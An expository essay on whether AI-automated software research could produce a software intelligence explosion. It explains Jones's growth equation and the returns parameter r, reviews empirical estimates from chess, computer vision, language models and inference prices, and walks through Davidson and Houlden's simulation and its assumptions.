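# Returns to AI software research and the case for a software intelligence explosion

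## How a growth model of ideas is applied to AI software

AI systems improve because developers use more computing power and learn to get more out of the computing power they have. Forecasters of AI progress use "software" to mean every source of improvement except extra computing power, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a model, and techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers. Human researchers have found most of these improvements so far, with growing help from AI. If AI systems did all of this research on a fixed stock of chips, two opposing effects would determine whether progress sped up or faded. Better software would amount to more and better researchers, who would improve the software faster. But the easy improvements would be found first, and each new one would take more research than the last.

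In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson narrowed the idea to software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Their analysis begins at full automation of AI research, when AI can do every task that human AI researchers do. They call such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation".

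The model holds hardware fixed because sceptics of an intelligence explosion usually point to how slowly chips are designed and made. That objection is much weaker if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration. The assumption is conservative, since companies would in fact keep buying chips.

### Jones's equation and the threshold

Most recent attempts to work out which pull wins borrow an equation from the economics of growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, ideas come from researchers, and a country with more researchers grows faster. Charles Jones thought the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version in which ideas get harder to find. Economists call it the semi-endogenous growth model. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research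 group that tracks trends in AI, Jones's law of motion takes this form:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software. E is research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant that sets the general pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises when more people work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times better.

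When β is above zero, progress slows if the research staff stays constant, so steady progress requires a staff that keeps growing. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate.

Now let AI do the research. Effort then depends on how much computing power runs the AI researchers and on how efficiently their software uses it, so E = cA, where c is the fixed stock of computing power. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

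growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and growth speeds up as software improves, while if λ is smaller, growth slows. Epoch AI calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", labels it borrows from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Since β is positive, growth speeds up when the ratio λ/β, written r and called the returns to software research, exceeds 1. At r = 1, software grows exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time.

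Doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, rewrite that factor in terms of r. When research consists of thinking alone, it is:

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The value of r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. The equation has no term for the computing power that experiments use, and Epoch AI cautions that it overstates the case for acceleration if software progress does not greatly reduce how much of it they need.

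When β is zero, as in Romer's fully endogenous model, past discoveries do not make the next one harder, and a constant research staff sustains a constant growth rate. Once AI supplies the research, the growth rate becomes θ · c^λ · A^λ, which rises with A for any positive λ. At λ = 1, each doubling of A takes half as long as the last. A forecaster who started from Romer's model would therefore predict an explosion from its assumptions alone.

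Jones's model is the harder test because the loop can fail in it. It also fits history better, because the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant. In a later review of idea-based models, Jones (1998, *Growth*) distinguished the two models by the effect of a larger population, which generally raises either the long-run growth rate, as in Romer's model, or only the long-run level of income, as in Jones's own.

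Theory does not determine λ or β, so r has to be measured. To do this, Davidson and Houlden ask how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. They use cumulative input because doubling a company's staff does not immediately double its technology. Two hundred people working for a year supply twice the input of one hundred. Past human research can then serve as a proxy for future AI research. If cumulative research input had doubled every two years while software doubled every year, r would be 2. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

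### A toy model of fizzle and explosion

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a deliberately crude model in which all progress consists of papers. The researchers are identical AI systems, which they call AGIs (for artificial general intelligence). Each AGI writes one paper a month and never gets faster. The papers make AGIs more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many. The model starts with one AGI, and the first doubling takes two papers. The number of papers needed then either triples or rises by half with each further doubling, depending on the scenario.

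| Doubling | AGIs at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Research gets harder in both cases. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as much research, each takes 0.75 times as long as the last. With a first doubling of two months, the durations then add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, when the number of AGIs in the model becomes infinite.

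The value of r follows from the paper counts. In the tripling case, the running total of papers goes 2, 8, 26, 80, and soon roughly triples with each doubling of software. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, since 2^1.58 ≈ 3, so r is about 1/1.58, or 0.63. If the papers needed for each software doubling grow by half each time, research grows by about 0.585 of a doubling per software doubling, and r is about 1.71. If the papers needed exactly doubled each time, r would be 1 and every software doubling would take two months. The toy AGIs never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1 in the general rule. The rule then agrees with the example, with each software doubling taking 1.5 times as long as the last in the tripling case and 0.75 times as long when the papers needed grow by half.

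Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson suppose that software is doubling in one month when full automation arrives, a figure chosen mainly for illustration. With r = 0.7, later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still makes software about 30 times better in slightly less than a year. They consider this roughly similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, including gains from hardware, but it would start from systems that could already do all AI research. With r = 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series takes less than three months.

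When r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it could start very fast. In a more extreme case, with a first doubling of three days and r = 0.9, Eth and Davidson get 30 doublings in the first year, or about five years' worth of progress at the pace they use for comparison. The second year brings about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's worth.

Leaving duplicated effort out of these paths exaggerates the contrast between them but does not change the threshold. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for its value. At that λ, each doubling on the r = 0.7 path takes about 20% longer than the last, instead of 35% longer, and each doubling on the r = 3 path takes about 76% as long as the last, instead of 63%.

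### What it means to double software

In the toy model, doubling software means running twice as many copies of the same AI on the same chips. Real improvements also make models faster and more capable, and a more capable model is not obviously equivalent to some number of weaker ones. Eth and Davidson ask, for example, how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold a useful conversation.

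Davidson and Houlden convert gains in capability and thinking speed into an equivalent increase in the number of AI copies. Either kind of gain doubles software if it raises AI's research output by as much as doubling the number of copies would. For example, if each copy of a new model advances AI research as fast as two copies of the old one, software has doubled, even if the new model costs just as much to run.

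The definition makes E = cA true almost by construction, but applying it requires estimating how many extra copies of a weaker model a given gain in capability is worth. Davidson and Houlden call their own conversions speculative. Eth and Davidson concede that the unit is even less clear before full automation, the period all the available data come from.

An easier approach is to let A measure only efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observes that such a model describes an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of unchanged ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also make themselves smarter.

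### Infinity in the equation

When r is above 1, Jones's equation with AI researchers has A reaching infinity by a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects it to happen. The equation must stop describing the world before that date. Exponential growth has a milder version of this problem, since it fits the early spread of a population well but fails as crowding sets in. An accelerating curve could likewise fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability before growth slowed. Davidson and Houlden include this slowdown by making r fall with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling on software.

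Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. He reduces the equation to a single power law, in which the amount added to A per unit of time is proportional to A raised to some exponent. (Ord calls the exponent r, but it equals 1 + λ − β, not λ/β, though both pass 1 at the same point.) Power laws are unusual in that any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. If each of A researchers instead contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another, the growth rate rises exponentially, yet A remains finite on every future date.

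Few formulas fall in the gap between exponential growth and a singularity, but the gap widens once Ord accounts for improvement coming in rounds. Researchers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to the next one, and Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite period only if their lengths shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not.

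The eight-month explosion in Eth and Davidson's toy model passes this test, but it requires the fifteenth doubling to take about a day and the twenty-sixth about an hour. If every upgrade took at least a month to go into service, the model would still have a finite number of AGIs after month eight, although each monthly upgrade would be proportionally bigger than the one before.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the scaffolding around a model can take seconds, but improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, takes months. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened generation times, become a fast exponential once they could not get any shorter, and level off as software neared some limit. He does not think this makes the process safe, because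 even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

Ord's argument also limits what a measured r can establish. In Jones's equation r is the same at every level of software, so a value above 1 today implies acceleration without end. Without the power law, returns measured over a limited range of software levels can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, though Ord still counts high returns as some evidence for one. Eth and Davidson defend the power law by analogy. For decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production, and in the wider economy research effort grows exponentially while income grows exponentially at a slower rate. They accept that this evidence is indirect, and they name the power law as one of the assumptions more likely to be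 wrong and overturn their analysis.

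## Measuring the returns to software research

When research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, from 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity in the American economy, the part of output that economists cannot attribute to extra workers or machines, grew by an average of 1.41% a year, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. This gives an r of about 0.27, so each doubling of research input brought a little over a quarter of a doubling in productivity.

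The data come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), used a slightly different calculation and got 0.32. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho refitted the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) with a model that allows for random fluctuations and got 0.25. Their paper is the main source of estimates for software.

They also showed that the economy-wide data can establish little. Research input and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. A standard test could not rule out that research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The estimate of r is firmer, but only if one assumes that research drives productivity.

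### Computer chess

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers measure how much their changes raise its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Extra computing time also raises the rating by a known amount, so Erdil and colleagues converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced it. A gain of about 99 Elo points equals a doubling of efficiency under this conversion. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes run each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform.

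Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the whole series, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ so much because division is reliable only on a steady growth path, and Stockfish was not on one. At an r of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, so under the fitted model most of the 55% could not have continued at that pace of testing. Progress was also uneven, with a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

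Chess is also the one case with usable estimates of the separate exponents, about 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Here the data favour an effect of research input on progress (p = 0.004). But the developers may have run more tests when they saw promising ideas to try, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for that. A rough 95% interval for r runs from 0.53 to 1.12, so even the best data are consistent with both acceleration and slowdown. Research input is also measured in Fishtest tests, which are computations rather than hours of human thought, so the estimate may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to researchers.

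### Estimates from a single growth rate

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true). They measured research input as the number of distinct authors with papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

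One growth rate is not enough to determine the unknowns in Jones's equation, so researchers used Bayesian inference. They began with a wide range of values, with a 90% interval for r from 0.03 to 37.5, and kept those that best fitted the observed growth rate. This narrowed the range a great deal in every field. But a single observation cannot show whether the equation is right, and the results depend on how the starting range is set.

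Some of the growth rates are rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues assumed that software efficiency had doubled every two years. They based this on the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency and another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The highest r in their study, 3.5, depends on this assumed rate.

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI applied the same approach to language models, using papers instead of authors as the input, and made a new estimate for computer vision. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists their results beside other published values. In the table below, the estimates with papers as the input are from Ho and Whitfill, the 0.32 is from Bloom and colleagues, and the rest are from Erdil and colleagues.

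| Domain | Output measure | Input measure | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess | Compute needed for a given playing strength | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Training compute for a given accuracy, halving every 9 months | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
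| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed to learn a task, halving every 11 months | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Solving efficiency, doubling every 2 years | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Solving efficiency, doubling every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Language models | Training compute for a given performance | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
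| Computer vision | Training compute for a given accuracy | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Only those for SAT solvers and language models lie wholly above 1. (Epoch AI, in its summary of the 2024 paper, calls none of the four Bayesian results statistically significant, but the paper's interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28.)

Returns in software look much higher than in the economy as a whole. Epoch AI finds it very plausible that r exceeds 1 in software, but concludes that the data are not strong evidence that software alone could sustain an explosion. It gives most weight to chess, where the data are best and the central estimate of r is below 1. It also notes that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds in the past. Faster chips may have let researchers test ideas they otherwise could not have, in which case software research on a fixed stock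 of chips would yield less than the historical record suggests.

### Who counts as a researcher

An estimate of r depends as much on the growth of research input as on the growth of software. Fast growth rates are easier to compare in log points, where 0.69 is a doubling and 1.10 a tripling. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown by 0.85 log points a year since late 2022, or about 2.3 times a year. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only 0.21 log points a year, or about 23%. If training efficiency improves by 0.99 log points a year, a common estimate for language models, the OpenAI figure implies an r of about 1.2 and the sector-wide figure an r of about 4.8.

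Neither count is clearly right. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field a narrow measure of input can grow much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. A narrow measure also leaves out borrowed ideas. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which pass information past a layer of a network and became common through work on computer vision. If outside research matters and grows more slowly than the staff of leading companies, company headcount overstates the growth of input and so understates r.

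If new recruits are less productive than existing staff, doubling the headcount less than doubles the research effort, so the true r is again higher than the measured one.

Leaving out experiment compute, by contrast, overstates r, because AI companies' spending on compute has grown faster than their staff. Ho and Whitfill weighted compute at about two thirds of research input and staff at one third, which raises the growth of input to about 1.15 log points a year. The same efficiency rate of 0.99 then gives an r of 0.86. That figure still assumes compute and staff grow together, and Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed stock of compute lowers r much further.

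### Training is not inference

In the feedback loop, better software matters because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The relevant measure is therefore inference efficiency, or how little computing power a trained model needs for a given task. The computer vision and language model estimates use training efficiency instead, and the reinforcement learning estimate uses the amount of experience a system needs to learn a task. These substitutions are harmless if all three measures improve at the same rate, but they may not.

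In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to measure inference efficiency from prices. They combined the prices that providers charged to run models between April 2024 and November 2025 with records of how much text each model processed on a benchmark, to estimate how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. To separate the effect of better software from that of shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can run them. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

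On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the remaining improvement was 3.2 times a year, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 times. This is close to common estimates for training efficiency, but it covers only models on the frontier of price and performance, which excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. When every open-weight model is included, the yearly factor is 0.85, which would mean that efficiency fell slightly, although the interval includes 1, or no change. Gundlach and colleagues defend the narrower sample by arguing that buyers normally choose the cheapest model with the performance they want, while some developers pursue other goals such as speed.

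Even the frontier figure may include gains that would be hard to repeat with a fixed stock of chips. Developers can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, for instance by training it on the outputs of a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in inference requires ten to a hundred times more training compute. Some of the apparent software progress in the price data may therefore come from larger training budgets.

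### How fast does efficiency improve?

The most widely used rate of software progress for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months. That is 0.99 log points a year, or about a 22,000-fold reduction in required compute over the whole period. Whitfill later argued that the method could overstate progress by up to a factor of nine. Laboratories with more compute also tend to have better algorithms and data, so a statistical model that assigns every laboratory the same software in a given year can fail to separate the effects of compute and software.

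Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They trained small language models with and without individual improvements from the period, such as better optimisers and activation functions, and compared how much compute each version needed. All the improvements they tested, including the change of architecture, together made the small models only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

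They explain most of the gap by scale-dependent gains, which grow with the amount of compute used in training. The main one was the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, well below that of the largest training runs, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times, made up as follows:

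- 352 times from the move to early transformers
- 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale
- 2.6 times from improvements that help equally at every scale

On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Ho and colleagues had estimated its share at about a fifth, though they warned that this could be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute productively.

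Scale-dependence makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network at a time, using more compute for each one but no new ideas. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. But they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate measured against that baseline is zero.

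This matters for r because a software intelligence explosion, by definition, takes place on fixed hardware, so growth that came from running old inventions at larger scale would stop. Tadepalli uses the scale-independent gain of 2.6 times over eleven years, or 0.09 log points a year, as the lowest of four estimates of efficiency progress.

That figure is probably too low for this purpose, because hardware can be fixed at a large scale. A company with a 2023-sized training budget would gain enormously from inventing the transformer, even if the budget never grew again. At that constant scale, the inventions in the reconstruction are worth the full 3,360-fold gain, or about 0.74 log points a year. Fixed hardware would instead limit what researchers could find next, since an invention that shows its value only at large scale is hard to discover without large experiments.

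The reconstruction also has weaknesses. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so extending the results to the notable models of 2023 requires extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better training data and everything after pretraining. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suspects that data explains much of the improvement. He points out that if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two are not so different in design. His best guess for all training, including the later stages, is still about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times.

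Staff at leading AI companies have grown by about 0.86 log points a year. Dividing the estimated rates of efficiency growth by that figure gives an r of 0.1 for the scale-independent rate, 0.86 for the constant-scale rate, 1.15 for the original language-model rate and 1.36 for the inference-price rate. Ho's guess would give about 2.7. Tadepalli averages four published rates, with half the weight on inference prices, and gets 1.07. All of these ratios are rough, because the staff figures begin in late 2022 while most of the efficiency data cover the decade before.

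## From measured returns to the speed and size of an acceleration

Historical estimates of r are based on human researchers whose computing power grew every year, so forecasters have to adjust them before applying them to AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson estimate from historical evidence that r is between 1 and 4, and lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. That range doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate or show how far an acceleration would go. Davidson and Houlden addressed both questions using a longer chain of adjustments and a simulation.

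### Adjusting r for AI researchers on fixed hardware

The simulation needs fixed-compute r, the value of r when cognitive labour grows but compute for experiments does not. Davidson and Houlden write it r_cog. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times:

- From 1.4 to 2.8, because better training efficiency also produces more capable models. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers about 1.7 times, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5 times. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2.
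- From 2.8 to 4, because the computer vision data leave out improvements that come after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting.
- From 4 to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- From 3 to 1.7, because fixed hardware would end the supply of new algorithms that work only at a larger scale. OpenAI measured image-recognition efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months, against Epoch AI's 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply by 9/16.
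- From 1.7 to 1.2, because returns should get worse as software nears its limits. They assume that these limits are ten orders of magnitude away, that r falls evenly to zero over that distance, and that software covers three of the ten by 2030.

Only the starting value and the 9/16 ratio come directly from measurements of AI progress, and the ratio compares two studies with different methods. The capability adjustment combines data with a judgement about which data to trust. The changes from 2.8 to 4 and from 4 to 3 are judgements, and the last step follows from a guess about the limits.

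These judgements matter because the answer is so close to 1. With a capability adjustment of 1.7 instead of 2, the same calculation would give about 1.0, and with 2.5 it would give about 1.5. In the online discussion of his paper with Houlden, Davidson tested this adjustment using effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. His median assumptions imply that training AI researchers with ten times more effective compute makes research four times faster. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. Davidson said he might have given capability too much weight, though he also thought 2.2 times was too small a benefit from smarter models.

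Davidson and Houlden also estimate r without counting capability gains. They get between 1 and 2, and conclude that r above 1 is still fairly likely. But this estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments that reduce r from 4 to 1.2 in their main estimate. The same proportional cut would reduce the efficiency-only estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on treating smarter AI systems as equivalent to many more researchers.

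### The simulation and its inputs

Davidson and Houlden extend Jones's equation by making research depend on both thinking and experiments. They multiply cognitive labour raised to a power α by experiment compute raised to the power 1 − α. This form has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more thinking can always make up for scarce compute, though with diminishing returns. With experiment compute fixed, the earlier formula for how doubling times change becomes

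2^(p(1/r − 1))

where r is now the fixed-compute r and p, equal to λα, takes the place of λ. At their median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only about 23% faster.

The simulation draws random values from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Fixed-compute r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
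| Parallel-labour parameter p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the limits of software | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the human but thinking 30 times faster, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Their equation gives a 15-fold speed-up, with a factor of 2.8 from the extra copies and 5.5 from the faster thinking. Faster thinking contributes more because one faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates equivalent to a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for the total, and about 28 times when asked about separate sources of speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

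### Guessing the limits from human learning

Software cannot improve forever, since no algorithm could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. To estimate how much room is left, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 30 years. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researchers takes about 10^28 operations, which would make AI training four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that the gap is two to six orders of magnitude.

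They then guess how far learning could improve beyond the human brain:

| Possible improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data, since the brain has about 100 trillion synapses but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to AI research | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from physical constraints, such as slow signals between brain regions | 3 to 100 times |
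| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between AI systems than between people | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they cut the high figure to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress at the recent pace.

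### The median case

Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before full automation. They start from Epoch AI's estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, then shorten this to six months to account for improvements after pretraining and to three to account for the value of capability gains. An eightfold speed-up reduces the first doubling to about 11 days.

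After that, the feedback loop has little effect. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the next doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Because r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress begins to slow. Progress at its fastest is no more than about a third faster than at the start.

If the eightfold pace continued for a year, software would make eight years of progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so those eight years equal four years of overall progress. The initial speed-up alone is enough to fit three years of overall progress into one, and it accounts for most of the median result.

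### The results and what produces them

The table gives the probability of each outcome in the main simulation and in two variants.

| | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden round their main results to about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were released roughly three years apart, and at recent rates three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

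They also give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. This figure follows from the range they chose for r, which is 0.4 to 3.6. They use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. The chance that r exceeds 1 is ln 3.6 / ln 9, or about 0.58. A range of the same width on a log scale would give a 50% chance if centred on 1.0 and about 68% if centred on 1.5.

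Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the paper, showed that simple arithmetic also roughly reproduces the headline results. If r were 1, making three years of progress in one year would require an initial speed-up of more than 6, which has a probability of about 60% under the range chosen for the speed-up. Making ten years of progress in one year generally requires r to exceed 1 and software's limits to be more than ten years of progress away. Each condition has a probability of about 60%, so the chance of both is a little over a third. The simulation gives a lower figure, about 20%, because r starts to fall long before software reaches its limits.

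Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress will not be 30 times faster over a year without a major change of paradigm, because even the top of their range for the limits leaves room for only 16 years of progress.

### Are the limits too narrow?

One reader of the paper asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits hardly constrain it. The reader also worried that such a formal model would make people overestimate the evidence behind the forecast. Davidson conceded that the limits were much more uncertain than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the brain and asked them to guess the size of each.

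He still thought the paper contained real evidence about the size of an explosion. If r is already below 1, for instance, distant limits make little difference. Ten orders of magnitude is also more improvement than many technologies have achieved, so r could fall below 1 well before software reaches those limits. Another reader pointed out that transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

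Davidson then reran the simulation, raising the upper limit on the possible gain beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The forecast of a moderate acceleration is therefore fairly robust to this guess, but the forecast that an extreme one is unlikely depends on it much more.

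### Retraining and gradual automation

If software doubles every 11 days, developers may not have time to train new models that use the improvements. Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's earlier paper that better algorithms could also speed up training runs and experiments. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six, because developers use one doubling to shorten training. When progress slows, training can take longer again, which softens the slowdown. The two effects largely cancel out, so the results hardly change. However, this version of the model sets no minimum training time, and Ord expects such a minimum to prevent endless acceleration.

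The gradual variant starts before full automation. AI's contribution grows over five years from a 10% boost to the full speed-up, while computing power also grows. Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 because the simulation now includes the software progress that their last adjustment allowed for. They also raise the median distance to the limits from 11 to 14 orders of magnitude. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%. Davidson later explained that gradual automation would slow the explosion if the other inputs stayed the same, so the increase comes from the new inputs.

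### A tenfold faster pace in 18 months

A more recent forecast relies on the feedback loop alone. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) took Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. They calculated that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, but so did Eth and Davidson, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

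The supplement averages the three fields to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster. This calculation includes no initial speed-up, so it is cautious in one respect. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could already support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's systems.

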